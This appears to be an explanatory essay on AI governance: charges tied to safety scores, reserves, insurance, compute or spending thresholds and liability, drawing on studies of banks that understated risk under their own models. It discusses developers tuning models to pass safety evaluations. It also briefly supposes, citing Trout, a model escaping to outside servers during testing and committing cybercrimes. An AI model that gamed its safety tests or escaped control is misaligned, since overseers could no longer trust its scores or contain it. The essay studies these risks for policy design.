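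These remedies mostly protect ECAR. ARS, the only real safety score in the system, has the least protection because none of the remedies addresses the most obvious form of test-tuning, which is training a model on the ARS test suite.

Mehta acknowledges that AI developers differ from banks in ways that weaken the comparison. A bank's accounts have to balance, which gives auditors something to check, but AI capability has no equivalent. Investors and trading partners continually reassess how risky a bank is, but no market does this for AI developers. Credit cycles last years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time to think. A central bank can lend money to a bank whose buffers fail, but nobody could do anything similar about a misaligned system that had already spread.

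Mehta also raises the objection that the system could copy banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. Mehta's answer is to start with a voluntary pilot and treat the measures as estimates that the pilot could correct or refute. The pilot would stage incidents, such as an employee stealing a model, and record how fast companies and government agencies respond. This would be a good test of the reporting system that Mehta proposes alongside the buffers, but a charge based on ARS needs evidence that models with a higher ARS go on to cause less harm, which the pilot wouldn't provide.

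### Reserves and the temptation they create

Other proposals charge money. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggested a tax with a very simple formula:

tax = revenue × misalignment.

Misalignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the AI system departs from the future that people say they want. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and a misalignment of 0.2 would pay $2 billion, and a developer whose system was perfectly aligned would pay nothing. Lowering measured misalignment from 0.2 to 0.1 would save the first developer $1 billion a year, even though nobody yet knows how to measure misalignment well.

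A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed a gentler version, a reserve set as a percentage of token revenue. Token revenue is what customers pay for the text that a model reads and writes. The percentages are illustrative, and the last column applies them to a developer with $10 billion in annual token revenue.

| Model | Reserve | On 10 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
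| Specialised, with formal proofs covering most of its outputs | 1–3% | 100–300 million |
| General, has passed standard evaluations and outside red-teaming | 5–10% | 500 million–1 billion |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | 2–3.5 billion or more |

Moving from the strictest tier to the middle one would free 1 to 3 billion dollars of the company's reserve, or about 2 billion at the midpoints. Moving from the middle tier to the lightest would free 200 to 900 million. The yearly saving is smaller because the company owns the reserve either way. If it could earn 15% by investing in its business and earns 4% on the reserve, holding 2 billion dollars in reserve costs it 220 million a year. It could spend almost that much every year on getting the model into the middle tier and still be better off.

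Some of that spending might go toward real safety. But whether a developer falls in the middle tier or the strictest one depends largely on passing the evaluations, so the scheme has a pass-or-fail threshold with a lot of money at stake. The former trader wants measures that resist gaming, preferably from independent researchers, but doesn't explain how to build them.

A reader's more basic objection was that banks hold capital because their failures cause direct financial losses, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. AI companies may cause financial losses too, but indirectly. The former trader agreed that the other harms matter more, but replied that money is the one thing policymakers can readily control. Fines alone wouldn't be enough, because a company would be unlikely to save for them in advance when doing so lowers its return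 to shareholders.

Accepting this reply means dropping half of the banking argument. A bank's capital both discourages risk and pays for losses, but a reserve of 3.5 billion dollars would cover very little of a catastrophe. The reserve would be useful almost entirely as an incentive, and that incentive can be no better than the score it is based on.

Trout doubts that the incentive would be strong, guessing that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash, or even 80 billion, in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, and it concerns a fixed sum that a company couldn't reduce by becoming safer. A reserve that shrinks as the score improves at least rewards the company for changing something. Still, if the intuition is roughly right, a reserve might be too small to persuade a company to delay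 a release but large enough to justify some tuning to raise its score.

### How insurers already charge by score

Insurers have more experience of this than AI regulators do. The American system for grading towns' fire protection descends from a schedule of 1915. It now scores them from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. They want insurers to price AI agents in a similar way. (Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in this market.)

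Leaving aside adjustments for the system's design, its industry and the danger of many customers suffering losses at once, their formula is

premium = severity × probability × usage / (1 − profit margin).

Red-teaming helps insurers estimate how bad a failure could be, and tests under normal conditions help them estimate how often the system fails. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year, tests suggest that it fails in one of every 10,000, and each failure costs $500. The insurer expects 200 failures and $100,000 in losses a year. With a 20% profit margin, it charges a premium of $125,000, and it would charge half that if the measured failure rate were half as high.

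The customer could tune for these tests as well, but if 400 failures then occur instead of the expected 200, the insurer loses money and raises the price. Trout and colleagues would also repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and give bigger discounts to customers who allow evaluators deeper access. They consider general benchmarks, the standard tests that compare many models, too blunt for pricing a particular system. They warn that an insurer who judges risks badly encourages gaming and attracts the most dangerous customers, because it charges them too little.

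There is some evidence that insurers' demands reduce losses. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But the insured companies may already have been more careful, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt cyber insurers have done much for security.

Most of this experience comes from modest losses that occur often enough to produce a steady flow of claims. Nuclear insurance is the exception, because serious reactor accidents are rare and catastrophic, and insurers there rely on engineers' reports about the plant. In AI, customers already push developers to prevent frequent, modest losses. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and they would leave society-wide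 disasters to special institutions with government support.

### Whether an imperfect charge beats none

Defenders of a charge can reply that developers already have reasons to raise their scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool, and reports a suspicion that developers choose training examples very close to the questions in SWE-Bench, a coding test. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that large technology companies also advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* notes that auditors and others increasingly treat safety scores as evidence. If developers are going to try to raise their scores anyway, a charge could at least introduce penalties for lying and auditors with legal powers.

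A fee or tax could also pay for the auditors. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give this as one of the main reasons to tax AI, because governments struggle to compete with companies for technical staff. A 1% fee on $10 billion of annual revenue would raise $100 million a year for testing. But Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax strong enough to change behaviour can encourage gaming, and they see such a tax as an addition to other rules.

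However, the suspicions about SWE-Bench concern a capability test, so they don't show how much developers already tune for safety tests. A marketing advantage also may not be comparable to the release of 2 billion dollars. A charge might add a little to the existing pressure or multiply it, and the claim that it would do little extra harm needs evidence that the increase would be small.

The case for an imperfect charge also depends on how much unmeasured safety work developers do without one. If Trout is right that they neglect catastrophic risks, a charge would displace little of that work, and even a badly gamed one would probably do some good. To check this, regulators would need to know how developers split their safety staff between tested and untested problems, and how that split changes once scores affect costs.

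Finally, the score must still correlate somewhat with safety once money depends on it. If developers tuned their models to the score until that correlation disappeared, the charge would not improve safety.

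## The case for charging on something other than scores

Some people who distrust scores would still charge AI developers, but would base the charge on facts that developers can't change by tuning a model, such as how much they spend on research, whether they have released the model, or how much damage it has done. Developers might still have to run safety evaluations, but the results wouldn't affect what they pay.

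### Rules that a passer-by can check

Economists usually prefer a tax to a ban, because a tax lets an activity continue where it is worth more than the harm it does. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that this preference overlooks the cost of catching cheats. One of its examples is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A shop that owes extra tax on Sunday sales can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to search the books to prove it. If the law forbids Sunday sales altogether, the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour who sees the shop open can complain.

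In their model, an inspector gains A from proving a violation. Proving it in court costs c, and discovering that someone has dodged a tax costs a further K. Inspectors will therefore enforce a ban if A is greater than c, but a tax only if A is greater than c + K. If A is 5, c is 3 and K is 4, they enforce the ban but not the tax.

Suppose that 100 factories each do 10 million dollars of harm, and that operating is worth 14 million to half of them and 4 million to the rest. A well-enforced tax of 10 million closes the less valuable half and leaves society 200 million better off than if there were no factories. A ban closes them all, for a net result of zero. A tax that nobody enforces closes none of them, and society loses 100 million. The ban is crude, but it is the best choice if inspectors won't enforce the tax.

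A score-based charge is like the tax. To check a score, a regulator has to repeat the evaluation and look for signs that the developer trained on it. A rule against releasing a large model before an outside audit would be easier to police, because customers, journalists and rivals can all see a release. (Banks face a similarly blunt rule, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights.)

In the model, a ban is better than an unenforced tax only because the industry as a whole does more harm than good, which may not be true of AI. If operating were worth 20 million to the better factories, the unregulated industry would leave society 200 million better off, and a ban would eliminate that gain. People disagree about whether AI development does net harm, so the argument supports a ban on one dangerous practice better than a ban on large models.

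Companies also find ways around simple rules. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, Glaeser and Shleifer report, they did so anyway through elaborate swap contracts. In AI, the most familiar simple rule is a threshold on training computation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that this computation is as easy to measure as it looks. A regulator has to decide whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted, and developers would have a reason to exploit the answers. Industry observers estimated that the later stages of training took 10 to 20% of the total computation. If a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and its developer could leave a final stage that used 15% of them out of the count, the total would fall to 0.935 × 10^26, below a threshold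 of 10^26.

A compute threshold can also miss a capable model when the developer isn't trying to game it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little computation to be covered by SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law and set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would regulate large developers instead of particular models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's framework uses a similar figure. Spending would determine only which companies the rule covers, and the duties would concern how a company works, including how it guards its secrets, vets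 its staff and monitors the models it uses internally. The paper doesn't choose among the possible duties, which could range from regular disclosures, or a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo.

One of its arguments applies directly to score-based charges. If regulation began when a developer found a dangerous property in a model, developers would have a reason not to look for one. That would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers. A charge that rises with bad results creates the same problem, unless the regulator decides which tests to run.

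Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from the company rather than any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system, and no model evaluation would show either. They compare developers to banks, where a lapse can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

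A developer could try to escape the rule by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. The law has ways to deal with this, such as the tests bank regulators use to identify companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

Relabelling could be harder to stop, especially if regulators charged a fee on spending above the threshold. With a 1% fee on research spending above $1 billion, a company that spends $5 billion would owe $40 million. Charging the fee on safety research would discourage some of the work regulators want, but exempting it would lead companies to label as much of their work as possible as safety research. A spending threshold would also miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no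 very good answer to that.

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, wants regulators to concentrate on what AI systems do after release. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and the executive chairman of several technology companies, including Arena, which evaluates AI models. Nobody can test in advance how a system will use a tool that doesn't exist yet, so Stoica would treat tests before release as a minimum qualification, like a driving test. Independent assessors would then keep studying the system's behaviour in real use. Developers' obligations would grow with the system's impact, autonomy and exposure. The law would protect developers who monitored in good faith, reported incidents and fixed them quickly.

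It is harder to tune a model for real use than for a fixed set of questions. But the developer holds most of the records, and it could leave out embarrassing ones or define "incident" narrowly. Legal protection would encourage honesty only if hiding an incident was likely to hurt the developer more than reporting it. Monitoring also finds some faults only after they have hurt somebody, which may be tolerable for bad travel advice but not for an engineered pandemic. Stoica's comparison with people has the same weakness, because governments let people drive without proof that they will never crash but ban them from keeping nerve gas even if they haven't misused it.

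### No reward for becoming safer

The developer that owes $40 million under the spending fee would owe the same amount whether its models were the safest on the market or the most dangerous. The main objection to basing costs on size or spending is that it doesn't reward developers for improving measured safety.

One reply is that a flat charge, like the flat fee for Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, at least doesn't draw a developer away from unmeasured safety work. But if developers neglect catastrophic risks, as Trout argues, a flat charge does nothing to correct this.

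Trout's own reply distinguishes care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. A charge that grows with the size of a company's operations can reduce activity even if it has no effect on care. Trout thinks competition probably makes AI companies release products too quickly and too widely, in which case some reduction would be useful. But the charge would have to be large to slow a company that expects to earn billions from its next model.

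Regulators can also require safety work directly and punish companies that skip it. This sets a minimum but gives companies no reason to exceed it. Rewarding further improvement without a score requires someone to make developers pay when things go wrong or to pay them more when nothing does, as customers already do to some extent.

### Pressure from buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider isn't harmed directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

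Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of a safer agency's gain comes from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because it negotiates a separate fee with each agency and keeps only part of the benefit its safety work creates. The agencies might all be better off if they paid it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal.

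As long as the agencies pay for some training themselves, the total amount of useful safety data is

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b is the cost of an unsafe model, A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, the amount of safety data is the square root of b × A / λ. A regulator who quadruples b through fines for accidents therefore doubles the amount of safety data and halves the accident rate. A subsidy that covers three quarters of the price of data has the same effect.

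Who should get the subsidy depends on whether the agencies are still paying for training. While they are, it should go to them, because any extra work by the provider lets them cut their own by an equal amount, and the total stays the same. Once they have stopped paying for training, the subsidy should go to the provider.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum | Raise safety if the minimum is above what the market already provides | Lower profits, so firms may not adopt AI or the provider may leave |
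| Fines for accidents | Raise safety by making accidents more expensive | Lower profits and possibly slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Raise safety if they go to the right party | Need public money |

This comparison is weak evidence about gaming because it comes from a model in which audits work perfectly. In practice, a company could avoid fines by settling quietly with people its chatbot harmed. A subsidized company could buy cheap data that teaches its chatbot almost nothing, because safety work in the model is measured by the amount of data.

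Buyers can be misled too. A travel agency can count complaints once the chatbot is running, but before it signs a contract it may have little evidence except published test scores. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, those scores diverged from customers' experience.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Since the model hasn't been sold yet, it has no customers who could punish the developer by leaving.

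### Liability and insurance

A court can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, and an insurer that covers the bill has a reason to check whether a developer with a good score is actually safe. The insurer can inspect the company, raise the premium or refuse cover. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because somebody else will pay. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

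Nuclear power provides some of the best evidence that they can. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants it covers. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, the premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the first rate would mean an accident every four years and the second an accident every 200. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so premiums probably overstate the risk they expect, but that margin alone is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold gap.

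Trout thinks mandatory insurance could have a similar effect in AI if governments designed the requirement carefully. A few leading developers would each have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't apply their normal exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't use a pure captive, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm, because it would do little to challenge its owner.

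Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. After speaking to people in the industry, Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, or $18 to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers would help pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to police each other. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers form a pool.

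American nuclear operators set up a mutual after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it now uses an industry body's inspections to help set premiums. But the operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders, though the accident itself may also have frightened the operators into taking more care.

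A badly designed insurance requirement could achieve very little. If it made many companies carry small amounts of coverage and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete for customers by charging too little, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use their captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

Even a good insurer can save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, and that employment insurers coached employers on avoiding lawsuits. Strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, leaves less to dispute. Under the ordinary negligence standard, courts compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could gain by keeping that practice undemanding.

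Developers could also try to influence the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that courts are easier to subvert than regulators, especially where wealth and political power are very unequal. Because liability comes as a rare but enormous payment, a company facing one has a strong reason to spend heavily on avoiding it.

### Losses too large or too rare to price

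Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. An insurer that covers the first $20 billion expects to lose $20 million a year, so a premium based on that figure would reflect only 2% of the total expected loss. The insurer would pay nothing if the catastrophe killed everyone, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

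Trout's partial answer is that precautions against insurable disasters should also help against worse ones, to the extent that they share causes. Governments could also insure the losses that companies can't cover. Their premiums would then be a tax on risk, and somebody would still have to estimate the risk.

Experience would help very little with that estimate. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is one in 1,000, and 99.9% if it is one in 10,000. An insurer with a clean ten-year record could hardly tell the two risks apart, although the fair premium for the first is ten times that for the second. Insurers have also missed dangers altogether. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost.

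An insurer can do some good without pricing the risk exactly. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could similarly require particular safeguards. But to decide which of two developers is more likely to cause a catastrophe, it would have to rely on inspections and safety evaluations, and developers could tune their models for those too. The insurer could at least change its tests without warning.

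## Did banks that set their own risk weights understate risk?

Banks have used their own models to set capital requirements for trading since the mid-1990s and, in Germany, for loans since 2007. Several teams of economists have compared the risks that banks reported with the losses that followed, and found that banks understated risk, especially when they were short of capital. It is less certain how large the error was and how much of it was deliberate.

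### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence, drawn from the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use the internal model approach, and those 45 held about half of the loans. They couldn't switch all their loans at once because a supervisor had to approve the model behind each portfolio, such as loans to small firms or to a particular industry. The bank also had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Supervisors delayed models that weren't ready and lacked the staff to examine all the others at the same time. The switch took up to five years, and banks couldn't choose individual loans to move or hold back.

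During those years, the same bank had some loans whose estimated default probability set its capital requirement and others whose estimate didn't yet count. It reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once. Suppose a toolmaker owes money to bank A, where the estimate counts, and to bank B, where it doesn't. Both banks are estimating the same probability, so they should arrive at about the same figure. (Loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so the toolmaker can't be safe for A and risky for B.)

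In fact, the estimates that counted were 22 to 29% lower. If bank B put the toolmaker's chance of default at 0.50%, bank A would typically put it at 0.36 to 0.39%. For a loan with the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement from 5.19 euros to between 5.85 and 6.09 euros per 100 euros of unsecured lending. The error therefore reduced the capital required for 1 billion euros of such loans by about 7 to 9 million euros.

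The loans that banks had moved to their internal models defaulted more often than the loans still waiting for approval to move, although banks had reported them as safer. The default record therefore doesn't support the innocent explanation that banks moved their safest loans first. On average, banks gave the loans under internal models a 1.8% chance of default, and 2.6% of them defaulted. They gave the loans still waiting a 2.6% chance, and 2.2% defaulted.

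Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, an increase of 76%, if their requirements had been based on actual default rates instead of their own estimates. That probably overstates the shortfall in a normal year, because the data run from 2008 to 2012 and include a severe recession, when even honest forecasts can be too low. In 2008 the banks expected 1.5% of the loans under internal models to default, and about 3% did. In 2010 they expected 2.0% to default, and 2.3% did.

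The comparison with the waiting loans is better evidence, because those loans went through the same recession. The banks' estimates for them were about right in 2008 and too high in every later year. The difference in error between the two groups was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012.

The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk well, and slightly better than the unapproved ones did, but the default probabilities they gave were too low. An AI safety test could similarly keep ranking AI models correctly while every score drifted upwards. A charge with a fixed scale would then fall for every developer, although no AI model had become safer.

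### Larger gaps where banks had more to gain

If banks lowered their estimates of default probability to save capital, the error should be larger where doing so saved more. The formula that turns default probabilities into risk weights is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on loans to them. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported default probability. The capital figures are per 100 euros of unsecured lending.

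| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital required | Capital at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The group that looked safest accounts for 24.4 billion of the 34.7 billion euros. But sorting loans by the reported figure would produce some of this pattern even if every bank were honest. When estimates contain random errors, the lowest group includes many of the loans whose estimates were too low by chance. Random errors can't explain everything, because they would also make the highest group's estimates too high, and those estimates were too low as well.

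Behn and colleagues also ran a test that reduces this problem by using each firm's average estimate across its banks. The understatement was still larger for safer firms, but the difference between a firm a quarter of the way up the risk scale and one three quarters of the way up was only about 7%. The sorting may therefore explain the steep differences in the table and part of the 34.7 billion.

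A cleaner test compares banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the firm, as did banks that depended more on income from lending. Banks with capital ratios above 16.7% didn't understate risk on average. Larger banks understated it less than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to save capital.

Banks also charged higher interest on the loans that they reported as safer. The average rate was 8.8% for loans under internal models and 7.9% for the waiting loans, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year. They interpret this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk and left it out of their reports. The register doesn't record interest rates, so they worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts for 11,759 of the nearly 300,000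 yearly loan records. A bank may also charge more because the customer has few alternatives.

### An error in the new loans

The German banks didn't lower their estimates for existing customers when the supervisor approved their models, though doing so would have cut their capital requirements. Behn and colleagues followed lending relationships that moved from one set of rules to the other and found no significant change in the estimated default probability.

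The extra error was in loans that banks made after the reform. Among loans under internal models, the error was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, for loans made in the 12 months after the reform than for those made in the 12 months before it. With a 1-point gap, if a bank had predicted a 2% default rate for both groups and 3% of the older loans defaulted, about 4% of the newer ones would have.

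Among loans outside the internal models, Behn and colleagues found no significant difference between those from 2006 and those from 2007. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation that banks lent more carelessly in 2007, just before the financial crisis. But there were far fewer loans outside the models than inside them, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

Behn and colleagues liken the result to Goodhart's law. Banks needed permission to alter their models, so the models stayed the same, but the banks' behaviour changed. A model of a company's default risk relies mainly on its accounts. It can also include judgements about, for example, the quality of its managers, and a loan officer can override the result. Suppose an officer hears that a firm is about to lose its biggest customer. Before the reform, recording the news only improved the bank's estimate. Afterwards,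 it also raised the capital requirement. An officer who left it out would make the estimate less accurate without falsifying any accounts.

This result matters more for AI than the billions of euros do. A regulator would probably check a safety evaluation on models built before the charge existed, when developers had less reason to tune their models to the evaluation. The evaluation could be accurate for those models and still overrate the safety of later ones. Rechecking the old models wouldn't reveal the problem, just as a supervisor who looked for a sudden drop in the German banks' estimates for existing customers would have found nothing.

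The lower requirements also helped banks that adopted internal models increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't adopt them. The increase was largest for firms with low reported default probabilities, as the reform intended, but the banks also understated those firms' risk the most.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, and banks had to validate them every year. But such errors are hard to spot in a small portfolio. If a bank has 1,000 borrowers and reports a default probability of 0.36% when the truth is 0.50%, the supervisor should expect 3.6 defaults a year and will see about five on average. A bank whose estimate of 0.36% is accurate would also have five or more defaults in about 29% of years, if defaults are independent. Behn and colleagues could see the error because they pooled the loans of 45 banks, whereas supervisors examined hundreds of models one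 at a time. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on the loans.

### Several banks rating the same loan

American regulators keep records of syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare 15 large banks' default estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. The data covered 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

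Banks with less capital estimated lower default probabilities. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower relative to other banks'. Across a portfolio, the difference in estimates between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point. Even a smaller difference is worth money to a bank, because lowering the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces its risk weight from 90% to 75% and its capital requirement by a sixth.

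Bold banks might both hold less capital and sincerely see less danger. To test this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. A bank still gave lower risk estimates when it had less capital, and its general attitude to risk is unlikely to change that quickly. Banks with little capital might also be choosier and join only the loans they consider unusually safe. Choosier banks did report lower estimates, but the link with capital remained after accounting for this.

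The link was also stronger for private companies, where outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. Among the eight banks with enough data on prices, the risk estimates of those with less capital explained less of the interest rates they charged. This suggests that they set prices using information they had left out of their risk estimates. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, concludes that banks underreport risk in response to capital constraints.

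Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital was stronger for riskier borrowers, while Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement for the safest. Both teams attribute their result to incentives. Behn and colleagues argue that a small change in the estimate saves the most capital when the borrower is safe, while Plosser and Santos argue that a bank needs a larger change for a risky borrower to save the same amount. Because incentives can be used to explain opposite results, neither result is strong evidence for that explanation. The results may conflict partly because the teams measured gaps differently. Plosser and Santos used percentage points, and gaps measured that way tend to be larger for riskier borrowers, while Behn and colleagues mostly measured gaps in proportion to the estimate.

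Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found much less evidence of bias in default estimates. They used a May 2011 survey in which nine large American banks reported their estimates for syndicated loans, including 659 loans that at least two of the banks held. The median estimated default probability was 0.36%, and when two banks assessed the same loan, their estimates differed by more than 0.17 percentage points half the time. But the differences mostly went in both directions. Compared with the median bank, only three of the other eight gave consistently higher or lower estimates.

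The banks differed more consistently in loss given default, the share of a loan that a bank expects to lose if the borrower fails to pay. Seven of the eight differed consistently from the median bank. For a loan on which the median bank expected to lose 41%, the lowest bank would have expected to lose 28% and the highest 58%. The capital requirement is proportional to loss given default, so the highest bank would have needed about twice as much capital as the lowest for the same loans.

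There may be honest reasons for such differences. Some banks are better at recovering money from failed borrowers, and the rules allow several ways of calculating the loss. Banks also have little data on defaulted loans, whereas they can compare their default probabilities with rating agencies' figures. Firestone and Rezende found that banks took larger shares of loans on which they expected smaller losses, as they would if they believed their own estimates. But banks would also want larger shares of loans that needed less capital, whether or not they believed the estimates. Banks with low default estimates were no more likely than others to have low loss estimates, so there was no sign of banks pushing both figures down together.

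Their result is weaker evidence against understatement than it appears, because these banks were still in a trial period. The banks' risk estimates didn't yet set their capital requirements, so the banks had less to gain from low estimates. But they expected the estimates to count eventually, and Plosser and Santos found a link between capital and risk estimates even though their data also included banks in a trial period. On one of their two measures of capital, though, the link was statistically significant only for foreign banks.

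Most of the borrowers in the survey were also large public companies with credit ratings, and fewer than 2% were private. The sample therefore contained few of the loans for which Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect. Both pairs of economists compared banks with one another, so if all nine American banks had understated risk by the same amount, Firestone and Rezende would have found perfect agreement.

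### Forecasts of trading losses

Loans can take years to go bad, but a bank can compare its trading forecasts with its results every day. Banks that use their own trading models report their value-at-risk, which in these data is the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate forecast about 0.63 times per quarter. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure and exceed it just as rarely, so if its losses exceed the forecast too often, the forecast was too low.

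Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity (its owners' capital) fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the forecast 1.17 more times in the next quarter, a large increase on the average of 0.54. They estimate that such a bank's forecasts were about 20% too low. If daily results follow a bell curve, forecasts with that error would fail about twice a quarter, which is consistent with the increase. In 2008, these banks had to hold an average of about $1.7 billion each in capital against trading risk, so understating that risk by a fifth would have lowered the requirement by about $330 million.

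In calm years the typical bank overstated this risk and held more capital than an accurate forecast would have required. Banks' forecasts failed 0.09 times per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 times from 2010 to 2013, far less often than they should have. From 2007 to 2009 they failed 1.52 times per quarter. The link with low equity was also strongest when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

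The crisis could have caused both the low equity and the bad forecasts, if the banks least prepared for it lost money and also had the worst models. The link between low equity and bad forecasts remained when Begley and colleagues controlled for shocks that affected all banks in a quarter, each bank's usual performance, and banks' exposure to mortgage securities.

They then used a rule that subjects a bank to closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements once its forecasts have failed five times in a year. A bank with three or fewer failures in the past three quarters could expect to stay below that limit and had a reason to be careful, while a bank with four to eight could expect to cross it anyway and had less to lose from another failure. In the next quarter, forecasts failed 0.28 times on average in the first group and 2.38 times in the second. But a bank whose forecasts have often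 failed probably also has a worse model, so the economists narrowed the comparison to banks with between two and seven past failures. The averages were then 0.50 and 2.48. The whole sample contained only 24 quarterly observations with four to eight failures, so the result could depend on a few banks in a bad year.

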